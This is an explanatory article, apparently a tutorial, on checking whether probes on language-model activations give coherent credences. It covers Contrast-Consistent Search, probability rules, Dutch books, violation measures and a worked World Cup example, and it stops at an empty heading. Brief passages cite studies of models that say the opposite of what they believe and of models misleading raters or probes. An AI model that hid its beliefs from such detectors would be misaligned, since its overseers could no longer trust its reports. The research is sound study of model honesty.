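# Testing whether a probe's credences are logically coherent when the answers are unknown

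## What is a probe's credence, and why test it for coherence?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. In doing so, the network produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and returns a number between 0 and 1. If the probe is meant to tell true statements from false ones, researchers often treat its output as the network's credence in a statement, meaning its degree of belief that the statement is true. For example, they would read an output of 0.9 for "Cats are mammals" as 90 per cent confidence.

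Researchers normally judge such a probe by its accuracy, which is how often its output falls on the right side of 0.5 for statements they know to be true or false. When nobody knows the truth, they can't measure accuracy, but they can still compare the probe's credences with one another. For instance, exactly one of a claim and its denial is true, so the credences in them should sum to one. Credences are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all, and a coherence check tests whether they obey a rule that follows from this definition.

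### Activations, layers and probes

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model processes text. The model splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small ordinary neural network transforms each vector separately. The final prediction depends only on the last token's vector in the last layer, so any information that affects the prediction must reach that vector. A probe typically takes just one vector as input, such as that of a statement's last token at a middle layer, and has no access to the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare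 the task to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim she is considering.

Most probes in this literature are linear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the standard form:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The product w·h measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the resulting score z to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. If true and false statements separate along w, w is a truth direction.

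One reason to use a linear probe is that a more powerful classifier might learn to solve the task by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Some evidence also suggests that linear probes are better calibrated. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of probe for predicting whether a model's answers were correct, using five open models and, in each domain, 600 training examples and 400 test examples. Linear probes had the best calibration, which means that about 80 per cent of the answers they scored at 0.8 were correct, and likewise for other scores. Probes with one or two hidden layers did worse in every domain. The paper attributes this to overfitting, so the ranking might change with far more training data.

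To train a probe with labels, a researcher marks statements as true or false, then uses logistic regression to fit w and b so that the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. Mass-mean probing is a simpler method that sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of probe alongside one trained without labels. Because label-free training has no answer key, researchers have used coherence as the training target instead.

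### Questions without an answer key

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on statements about capitals, sums and animals, and it does well on held-out statements of the same sort. She now wants the network's credence that climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. Herrmann and Levinstein list this among the claims that cannot go into a test set, although we would very much like to know a model's credence in them. The answer to a forecast eventually arrives, but an open mathematical conjecture may stay open for centuries, and some judgments may be so far beyond human skill that people could not recognise the right answer if they saw it.

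High accuracy on easy questions is only limited evidence that a probe tracks truth. A usable test set consists of settled, unambiguous facts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on such facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, being believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community. A probe that tracked any of these properties would score as well as one that tracked truth. But they no longer coincide with truth on the questions for which the researcher wanted the probe.

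Labels are also limited by what people know and can judge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from this problem. A model that learns to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and one that learns to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. A companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, gives the example of a future model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates and becomes very good at predicting articles for future dates. Such a model would in some sense contain knowledge that no person has, so no person could write the labels for a probe meant to extract it. The post argues that a method without human labels is more likely to carry over from questions people can judge to questions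 they cannot, because it treats both the same way.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues' method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), made coherence central to this line of work. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes a contrast pair, which consists of one text, x+, in which the answer is "Yes", and another, x−, in which the answer is "No", and feeds the two texts to the model separately. The resulting activations differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so CCS suppresses the first by subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

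A linear probe with a sigmoid then assigns a probability to each text, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

(p(x+) + p(x−) − 1)² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two outputs sum to one and grows with the square of the discrepancy. A probe could make this term zero by returning 0.5 for every text, so the second term penalises the smaller of the two outputs, which pushes one output in each pair towards zero. The second term alone is not enough, because a probe could make it zero by returning 0 for every text. Together the terms favour a probe that puts one text in each pair near 1 and the other near 0.

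If a probe returns 0.9 for the "Yes" text and 0.2 for the "No" text, the outputs sum to 1.1, which is 0.1 too high, so the first term of the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The second term is the square of the smaller output, 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. CCS's final credence in "Yes" is 0.85, the average of the direct credence, 0.9, and the credence implied by the "No" text, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Only the first term measures coherence. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the loss as a measure of incoherence plus a measure of indecisiveness. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent, yet their loss is 0.16, more than three times that of the incoherent pair just considered. Burns and colleagues instead interpret the second term as the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, but that law does not require anyone to know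 which. Someone who gives a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads is being coherent. An honest credence on an open question may well be near 0.5, so CCS suits questions to which the model has a firm answer.

The loss also doesn't determine which answer is true, since it is still 0.05 if 0.9 and 0.2 are swapped. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of matching the probe's two sides to "Yes" and "No" and kept the more accurate one, which requires known answers. An appendix sketches how conjunctions could in principle identify the right match without known answers.

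Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy over five models. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer gave 67.2 per cent, and logistic regression with labels, which Burns and colleagues treated as a ceiling, gave 83.7 per cent. A probe trained without labels could therefore find something correlated with truth, at least on questions that people had already answered. According to the companion post, the experiments do not show that the method recovers superhuman knowledge, or that it separates a model's own view from a prediction of what a human would say. Critics soon argued that far too many solutions satisfy the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can meet its consistency requirement.

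CCS uses coherence to find a probe without labels. A coherence check also needs no labels, but it tests an existing probe, which may have been trained by any method.

### Where the incoherence might lie

Two clashing credences from a probe don't necessarily mean that the model contradicts itself, because three different things might be incoherent and the check tests only one of them.

The most familiar source of a model's credences is its spoken answers. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the usual ways of getting a degree of confidence from them: ask the model to state a percentage, ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, or look up the probability that the model gives to the word "True". Any of these methods can yield incoherent numbers, and the numbers can change for reasons that have little to do with belief.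 For example, the share of "Yes" among a hundred answers depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

A model's internal representation is whatever the network computes about the truth of a claim. Burns and colleagues tried to make this differ from the model's answers by putting a string of wrongly answered questions before the real one. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this cut the accuracy of the direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. A prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result also depended on which activations the probe used, since CCS fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent on those from the decoder,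 the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer.

The third candidate is the probe's reading, which is what a coherence check measures. A probe may respond to the word "not" as well as to truth. If it does, its credences in a claim and its negation will be inconsistent even if the network represents both correctly. Hess and Levine say that high incoherence may mean either that the model has no beliefs about the claims or that the probes missed the right features. A probe can also track the wrong thing altogether. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and found that many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods. A coherence check may miss this kind of failure, because a conspiracy theorist's beliefs can be consistent with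 one another.

### Is it really a credence?

Some researchers already treat probe outputs as a model's degrees of belief, although theory has not yet justified this. Schouten and colleagues speak of "belief probes" and assume that they approximately recover a model's degrees of belief. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) calibrate probes on twelve models and treat the outputs as probabilities of belief. The main justification is that the outputs predict truth better than chance and lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeling and Street think this is not enough. Activations could carry information about truth without being beliefs. For example, if a model had desires whose strength happened to vary with the truth of claims, a probe could use those just as well. A belief-like state also need not come in degrees. Herrmann and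 Levinstein would count a representation as more or less belief-like depending on how accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects it is, and how far the model uses it to produce its output.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model that has only learned to predict text may have no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of such a model are defective only if they predict text badly. Later training that rewards truthfulness could give it beliefs. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that early belief probes failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested newer detectors on 13 models that verifiably believed the opposite of what they said, and every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities lost much of its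 accuracy.

We can check a probe's credences for coherence without settling this dispute. The check only requires that the probe assign numbers to claims, and the rules of probability apply to those numbers whether or not they represent beliefs.

### Failing and passing are not symmetrical

Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. Nobody knows which it is, but it must be one or the other. Suppose a probe returns 0.8 for "even" and 0.6 for "odd". The correct values are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Both pairs sum to 1, as do any reasonable credences between them. The probe's credences sum to 1.4, so we can tell that they are not both right without knowing whether the number is even or odd.

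The nearest coherent pair to credences of 0.8 for even and 0.6 for odd is 0.6 and 0.4, and its total squared error is 0.08 lower whether the number is even or odd. If the number is even, the squared errors add up to 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 for the original pair and 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 for the coherent pair. If it is odd, the totals are 0.80 and 0.72. Hess and Levine cite a theorem that extends this result to any scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting their real beliefs. Under such a rule, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever the outcome.

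Suppose the probe instead returns 0.05 for "even" and 0.95 for "odd". These credences sum to one, so they pass the check. But if the number of stars is even, both are badly wrong, and their squared errors total about 1.8, more than four times the total for the incoherent pair. A probe that returned 0.95 and 0.05 would also pass, so the rule can't be used to choose between the two.

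## Which rules must related credences obey, and how is a violation measured?

The star example used the rule that credences in a claim and its denial must sum to one. Probability theory also limits credences in claims that imply each other, overlap, or together cover every possibility. The table lists the rules that matter most for coherence checks, where p(A) is the credence in A. Most of them come from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which uses ten such rules to test language models that forecast future events.

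| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.8 for "It will rain tomorrow" requires 0.2 for "It will not rain tomorrow" |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A′) if A and A′ mean the same | "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is shorter than Ann" need equal credences |
| Implication | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | "Rex is a poodle" can't get more than "Rex is a dog" |
| Monotonicity | p(A₁) ≤ p(A₂) ≤ p(A₃) if each claim implies the next | "People will land on Mars by 2030" can't get more than "by 2035", nor that more than "by 2040" |
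| Conjunction | max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) | With 0.8 for rain and 0.7 for wind, "rain and wind" must get between 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Disjunction | max(p(A), p(B)) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min(1, p(A) + p(B)) | With the same credences, "rain or wind" must get between 0.8 and 1 |
| Partition | p(A₁) + … + p(Aₙ) = 1 if exactly one claim is true | Credences in a home win, a draw and an away win sum to one |
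| Product | p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A) | 0.5 that she applies and 0.4 that she gets in if she applies make 0.2 that she does both |
| Total probability | p(B) = p(A) × p(B given A) + p(not A) × p(B given not A) | If p(rain) is 0.3 and the train is late with probability 0.5 in rain and 0.1 otherwise, p(late) is 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22 |

The lower bound on a conjunction is probably the least familiar of these. If 80 per cent of days are rainy and 70 per cent are windy, the shares total 150 per cent, so at least 50 per cent of days must have been counted twice, as both rainy and windy.

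The other rules depend on the paraphrase rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats it as a precondition for coherence, because a credence that attaches to a wording rather than to what the wording describes isn't a credence in a claim. A system that answers each question separately can easily break the partition rule. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, cites an audit of a commercial decision model whose probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average.

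The product rule and the rule of total probability need a conditional credence, p(B given A). We can think of it as the fair price of a bet on B that both parties cancel if A is false. It is not a credence in a claim that is simply true or false.

Now suppose that a probe returns the following credences, where A is "It will be warm tomorrow" and B is "It will rain tomorrow":

p(A) = 0.7, p(not A) = 0.4, p(B) = 0.6, p(A and B) = 0.2

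The probe's credences in A and its negation sum to 1.1 instead of 1, so they violate the negation rule by 0.1. Its credences also violate the conjunction rule by 0.1, because credences of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in B require a credence of at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3 in "A and B", and the probe's is 0.2.

Checking claims two at a time can miss a conflict. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, describes a doctor who believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes. Her data show each gene in 60 per cent of patients. If her belief is true, every patient has at least one of any two genes, and the disjunction rule allows this probability of 1 when each gene has probability 0.6. But the data conflict with her belief when all three genes are considered together, because patients have 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of the genes on average, and the average would be at least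 2 if her belief were true.

### The coherent set

To catch every possible conflict, we can start from the ways the world might be, each described by a valuation. A valuation assigns true or false to every claim and respects the logical connectives, so no valuation makes "A and B" true and A false. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, each valuation becomes a list of numbers, which we can plot as a point.

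A probability distribution gives each valuation a weight, and the weights sum to one. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the valuations that make it true. A list of credences is therefore coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the valuation points. All such averages form the coherent set, which is a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are the valuation points.

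Hess and Levine draw this set for three claims, "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". All possible credences in the three claims fill a cube with sides of length 1. Only four of the cube's eight corners are valuations, and these four are the corners of a tetrahedron inside the cube. Each face of the tetrahedron corresponds to an inequality that coherent credences must satisfy, as this table shows.

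| Possible world | Corner: A, B, A and B | Inequality for the face opposite this corner |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | (1, 1, 1) | p(A and B) ≥ 0 |
| Warm and dry | (1, 0, 0) | p(A and B) ≤ p(B) does not bind here; p(A and B) ≤ p(A) does |
| Cold and rainy | (0, 1, 0) | p(A and B) ≤ p(B) |
| Cold and dry | (0, 0, 0) | p(A and B) ≥ p(A) + p(B) − 1 |

The four inequalities together make up the conjunction rule. The probe's credences of 0.7 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in "A and B" give a point outside the tetrahedron, beyond the face opposite the "cold and dry" vertex.

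The tetrahedron fills one sixth of the cube, so three credences picked at random would satisfy the conjunction rule about one time in six. For a claim and its negation, the coherent set is a diagonal of a square, and two random credences would almost never lie exactly on it. Satisfying an inequality is therefore weaker evidence than nearly satisfying an equation.

### The Dutch book theorem

The statistician Bruno de Finetti described coherence in terms of a bookmaker who buys and sells bets at prices equal to her credences. A bet on A costs p(A) and pays 1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. A Dutch book is a set of bets on which she loses money in every possible world. According to the Dutch book theorem, someone can make a Dutch book against her exactly when her credences are incoherent.

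In Finger's notation, a bettor chooses a stake σᵢ on each claim, positive if he buys the bet and negative if he sells it. Write vᵢ for the value of claim i in valuation v, either 1 or 0. The credences p₁, …, pₙ are incoherent if and only if some choice of stakes gives

σ₁(p₁ − v₁) + … + σₙ(pₙ − vₙ) < 0 for every valuation v

The left side is the bookmaker's balance. In the example, the bettor can sell her one bet on A for 0.7 and one on "not A" for 0.4. She pays 1.1 and gets back exactly 1, so she loses 0.1 whether or not A is true.

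He can also use the conjunction to guarantee her a loss. He sells her a bet on A and a bet on B for 1.3 in total and buys a bet on "A and B" from her for 0.2, so she pays 1.1 net. If it is warm or rainy or both, she receives a net 1 and loses 0.1. If it is neither, she loses 1.1.

To prove one half of the theorem, suppose the credences are coherent. Then they come from some probability distribution, and her average balance under that distribution is zero, so her balance can't be negative in every world. For the other half, suppose the credences lie outside the coherent set. Because that set is convex, a plane can separate it from them, and the plane's coefficients give the stakes for a Dutch book.

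Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because the theorem holds in both directions, a set of credences that passes the full check cannot fail any other coherence test on the same claims. Credences that pass a check of only a few rules can still fail another test, as in the example of the doctor and the three genes.

### Measuring the size of a violation

A Dutch book shows only whether credences are incoherent, not how incoherent they are. As *From Prompts to Posteriors* notes, a bettor who multiplies all his stakes by a thousand also multiplies his profit by a thousand, so the profit does not measure the degree of incoherence. Real credences almost never satisfy a coherence equation exactly, so researchers need a way to tell a rounding error from a serious conflict.

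The simplest measure is the raw gap, the amount by which a rule fails. In the example, it is 0.1 for both the negation rule and the conjunction rule. Raw gaps are easy to read but hard to compare across rules. Ten credences in a partition that are each 0.01 too high produce a gap of 0.1, and so does a single credence that is 0.1 too high.

Squared distance treats all the claims together. For credences q₁, …, qₙ it is

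min over coherent c of (q₁ − c₁)² + … + (qₙ − cₙ)²

For a claim and its negation alone, this is half the square of the raw gap, or 0.005 in the example. The coherence term in the CCS loss is the full square of the gap.

For all four credences in the example, the nearest coherent vector is (0.64, 0.36, 0.58, 0.22), in the order A, "not A", B, "A and B". The first two values sum to one, and the last equals 0.64 + 0.58 − 1, the lowest probability "A and B" can have given the values for A and B. The vector corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for warm and rainy weather, 0.42 for warm and dry, 0.36 for cold and rainy, and zero for cold and dry. Its squared distance from the original credences is 0.06² + 0.04² + 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.006.

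Kato instead uses the absolute distance, a weighted sum of the sizes of the corrections to each claim. This gives a different nearest vector, (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2), which changes only the credence in A. Squared distance spreads the change over all four claims because it penalises one large correction more than several small ones. The absolute distance doesn't show that the credence in A was the faulty one, because neither distance uses any information about the weather.

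The weighted absolute distance is also the largest profit a bettor can guarantee if his stake on each claim is limited to one unit times the claim's weight. In the example, with equal weights of a quarter, this profit is 0.025. Andrews instead limits the bettor's total stake to one unit. The bettor then does best by staking half a unit against A and half against "not A", a Dutch book that earns 0.05.

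Binary Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their logarithms. For a single claim, with c as the coherent credence and q as the probe's, it is

c ln(c/q) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − q))

Hess and Levine interpret the divergence as the extra surprise expected from believing q when the true probability is c, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome. As with squared distance, we add up the divergences over the claims and find the coherent vector with the smallest total. For the four credences in the example, that total is about 0.014. Hess and Levine also consider the divergence with c and q exchanged. Minimizing that version gives the most likely coherent probabilities if each credence is a frequency observed in independent trials.

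Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric keeps the idea of a guaranteed profit but removes the unlimited stakes. They treat the credences as prices offered by a market maker, who adjusts her prices as a trader bets. If the trader moves the price of a claim from q to r, he earns ln r − ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − q) if it is false. The metric is the largest total profit that he can guarantee in every possible world. For a claim and its negation it has a closed form:

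V = −2 ln( √(p(A)(1 − p(not A))) + √((1 − p(A)) p(not A)) )

For credences of 0.7 in A and 0.4 in "not A", the trader's profit is −2 ln(√0.42 + √0.12), or about 0.011, whether or not A is true. He earns it by moving the price of A to 0.652 and the price of "not A" to 0.348. If A is true, he loses 0.072 on A and gains 0.083 on "not A". If A is false, he gains 0.149 on A and loses 0.138 on "not A".

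The same formula applies to two paraphrases of a claim, with the credence in the second paraphrase replacing 1 − p(not A). Credences of 0.7 and 0.4 in two paraphrases would give a raw gap of 0.3 and a guaranteed profit of 0.095. The product rule has a similar formula, which treats p(A) × p(B given A) and p(A and B) as credences in two paraphrases. For most other rules, Paleka and colleagues compute the metric numerically.

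For unconditional claims, the arbitrage metric equals the smallest total binary KL divergence. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing between differences in probability and differences in log probability.

### Small gaps near 0 and 1

That choice matters most when credences are extreme, as these pairs of credences in a claim and its negation show.

| p(A) | p(not A) | Raw gap | Squared distance | Binary KL and arbitrage |
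|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.057 |
| 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.022 |

The first three pairs are equally incoherent by raw gap and by squared distance. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 is more than five times as incoherent as the pair 0.50 and 0.60 by the arbitrage metric. The last pair has half the raw gap of 0.50 and 0.60 but about twice the arbitrage profit.

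Subtracting a credence in "not A" from 1 gives the credence in A that it implies. If a probe gives 0.50 to A and 0.60 to "not A", the second credence implies 0.40 for A. The odds on A are even by the first credence and 2 to 3 by the second, which is a factor of 1.5. If the probe instead gives 0.89 to A and 0.01 to "not A", the sum still misses 1 by 0.10, but the two credences in A are now 0.89 and 0.99. The odds are about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1, a factor of 12, which matters a great deal to someone who bets at long odds.

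The same point applies to the score that a linear probe computes before the sigmoid, because this score is the logarithm of the odds. Credences of 0.50 and 0.40 differ by 0.4 in score, while credences of 0.89 and 0.99 differ by 2.5. Near 0 and 1, the sigmoid compresses large differences in score into small differences in probability, and the raw gap measures only the difference in probability.

For a small raw gap g, Hess and Levine approximate the binary KL divergence as g²/(4m(1 − m)), where m is the average of the direct and implied credences in A. The denominator is 1 when m is 0.5 and falls towards zero as m approaches 0 or 1, so the same gap gives a larger divergence there. Paleka and colleagues prefer a logarithmic measure for this reason, and because guaranteed profits from violations of different rules are in the same unit and can be added.

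A logarithmic measure reduces the advantage of extreme credences but does not remove it. Hess and Levine calculate that if a probe's scores for a claim and its negation contain independent random errors of the same size, the expected KL divergence is proportional to m(1 − m). A probe with credences around 0.95 will therefore look about five times as coherent as one with credences around 0.5, even if their scores have equally large errors. With squared distance, the factor is about 28. Anyone who compares two probes should therefore check whether one simply gives more extreme credences.

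Researchers also have to decide how much incoherence to tolerate. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the arbitrage metric is 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110 per cent chance of winning the US presidential election, for example 0.5 and 0.6. The pair 0.7 and 0.4 just fails. The threshold permits much smaller gaps near 0 and 1, so 0.96 and 0.01 also fail, although their sum is only 0.03 short of 1.

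The threshold is a convention, meant mainly to allow for noise. An election model that gives a candidate 48 per cent on one run and 50 per cent on the next can still be useful. Paleka and colleagues therefore offer a second measure, based on sampling. They imagine a forecaster who samples possible worlds at random and reports how often each event occurs in them, then calculate how many standard deviations separate the actual credences from what such a forecaster would report. A probe on fixed activations does not vary between runs, so the relevant noise comes from the wording of the claims and from how the researcher trained the probe.

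All these measures assume that each claim is either true or false. Dies and colleagues extend the squared distance to credences under a logic with a third truth value.

### The nearest coherent credences score better

The distance to the coherent set is directly linked to accuracy. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the theorem behind the star example, that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. It also proves that coherent credences never have such an alternative. Both results hold for every continuous scoring rule that is proper, meaning that it rewards honest reporting.

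Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is proper, but absolute error is not. Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster whose real credence is 0.6. Under absolute error, she expects a penalty of 0.48 if she reports 0.6 and 0.47 if she reports 0.65, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

Replacing incoherent credences with the nearest coherent ones, measured by squared distance, reduces the summed squared error by at least that squared distance. In the example, replacing (0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2) with (0.64, 0.36, 0.58, 0.22) should therefore reduce the error by at least 0.006, and the table shows that it does.

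| Possible world | Error of the probe's credences | Error of the nearest coherent credences | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 1.050 | 1.044 | 0.006 |
| Warm and dry | 0.650 | 0.644 | 0.006 |
| Cold and rainy | 1.050 | 1.044 | 0.006 |
| Cold and dry | 1.250 | 1.204 | 0.046 |

The proof is geometrical. Each possible world is a corner of the coherent set, and the summed squared error in that world is the squared distance from the credences to the corner. One line runs from the incoherent credences to the nearest coherent point, and a second runs from that point to any corner. Because the coherent set is convex, the two lines meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to the corner is therefore greater from the incoherent credences than from the nearest coherent point, by at least the square of the first line's length. In the example,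 the nearest point lies on the face that joins the first three worlds. The lines meet at exactly 90 degrees for each of those corners, so the improvement is exactly 0.006 in all three worlds.

Replacing the probe's credences with coherent ones can increase the error. If the weather is warm and rainy, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2), which was nearest in absolute distance, has a summed squared error of 1.12, compared with 1.05 for the probe's original credences.

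Predd and colleagues extend the proof to other proper rules by replacing squared distance with a divergence suited to each rule. For the logarithmic rule, this is binary KL divergence. In Hess and Levine's version of the theorem, moving to the nearest coherent credences improves the score by at least the divergence in every world, which explains why the divergence equals the arbitrage metric. A trader who moves the prices to those credences is guaranteed a profit of at least the divergence. He can't guarantee more, because his average profit under the corresponding probability distribution cannot exceed the divergence. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) reports that the betting and penalty definitions of coherence also agree for conditional credences.

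The improvement is in the total penalty, and an incoherent probe can still be well calibrated on each kind of claim. Kato gives a simple example. Suppose that A is true in half of all cases, and a probe always gives A the correct credence of 1 or 0 but always gives "not A" 0.5. Both sets of credences are calibrated, since "not A" is true half the time, yet they sum to 1.5 or 0.5 in every case instead of 1. The credences can be improved, because the probe already has the information it needs to give "not A" the right credence, but their distance from the coherent set does not measure the calibration error of the separate credences.

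### The cost of checking many claims

A full coherence check is easy with only a few claims. A computer can list all the possible worlds and use linear programming to look for weights on them that reproduce the credences. Andrews notes that this takes polynomial time in the number of claims and worlds. But the number of worlds can double with each independent claim. Three independent claims give 8 worlds, ten give 1,024 and forty give more than a trillion.

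Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem remains NP-complete even if each claim is a disjunction of at most two simple claims or their negations, a case in which ordinary logical consistency is easy to check. A version with conditional probabilities is also NP-complete.

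The proof turns a colouring puzzle into a coherence check. The puzzle is to colour each point of a network red, green or blue so that no two linked points have the same colour. For each point, the claims that it is red, that it is green and that it is blue each get a credence of 1/3. Every claim that a point does not have two particular colours gets a credence of 1, as does every claim that two linked points do not share a particular colour. If these credences are coherent, every world with positive probability is a solution to the puzzle. Conversely, if the puzzle has a solution, rotating the colours gives two more, and assigning each of the three a probability of 1/3 reproduces the credences. A fast general check for coherence would therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

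If the credences in k claims are coherent, some distribution over at most k + 1 worlds reproduces them. Such a distribution is a short proof of coherence that is quick to verify, though it can be hard to find. Because so few worlds are needed, Finger's algorithm starts with a few and adds others only when they might help. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for claims about at most two variables each, provided that the connections between variables form a tree.

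Large problems are sometimes manageable in practice too. In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) built a market maker that removes arbitrage by moving prices to a nearest coherent point. Pricing without arbitrage is at least as hard as the coherence problem in the worst case. But their method made prices more accurate when they ran it on bets about the 2010 US college basketball tournament, which had 2⁶³ possible outcomes.

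## How is a coherence check on a probe carried out?

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe on settled facts and wants to know whether its credences about the 2030 men's football World Cup are coherent. The check has six steps.

1. Choose base claims. Nobody has to know the answers, but each claim must turn out either true or false. She starts with "A European team will win".
2. Write related claims, such as "A European team will not win", "A South American team will win", "A team from another continent will win" and "Spain will win", which implies the base claim.
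3. Verify that the logical relations really hold.
4. Run the network on each claim separately, record the activations and apply the probe.
5. Score the violations, for instance by raw gap or with the arbitrage metric.
6. Compare the scores with those of baselines that contain no information about football.

Suppose the probe returns 0.62 for a European win, 0.38 for no European win, 0.41 for a South American win and 0.17 for a win by another continent. The first two credences sum to 1, as the negation rule requires. But the credences for Europe, South America and other continents sum to 1.20 when they should also sum to 1, so testing only negation would miss the conflict.

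### Claims that really are related

The three continental claims form a partition only if the tournament takes place. A probe that assigned a 5 per cent chance to cancellation could coherently give the three claims credences that sum to 0.95. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, avoid this problem by telling the model in every question, with a definition, that exactly one of the item's three possible labels applies. They ask ten questions about each item. For each label, they ask whether it applies, whether it does not apply and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth question is which label applies.

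Negation needs particular care. "Every favourite will not reach the semi-finals" can mean that none will or that not all will, and only the second meaning is the negation of "Every favourite will reach the semi-finals". Li and colleagues ask "Is it true that the label is not X?" because "Is the label not X?" can sound like a leading question. They also replaced the label names "yes", "no" and "maybe" to avoid asking whether a label is "not no".

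Statements with opposing views are not always negations of each other. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) pair "Feminists advocate equality" with a claim that feminists have no interest in equality and hate men, and they acknowledge that such pairs are not strict negations. Both statements could be false, so coherent credences in them can sum to less than one.

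The network should process each claim in a separate context. Otherwise, the activations for a later claim could carry over what the network computed for an earlier one. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that credences formed in different contexts still have to agree, because all the questions concern the same world and separate prompts only give separate estimates of probabilities on it. By the conjunction rule, a person who discusses rain in one conversation, and rain and cold in another, still shouldn't consider rain and cold together more likely than rain alone. Their argument seems right as long as the prompts themselves supply no evidence about the answer.

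### Layer, token and centring

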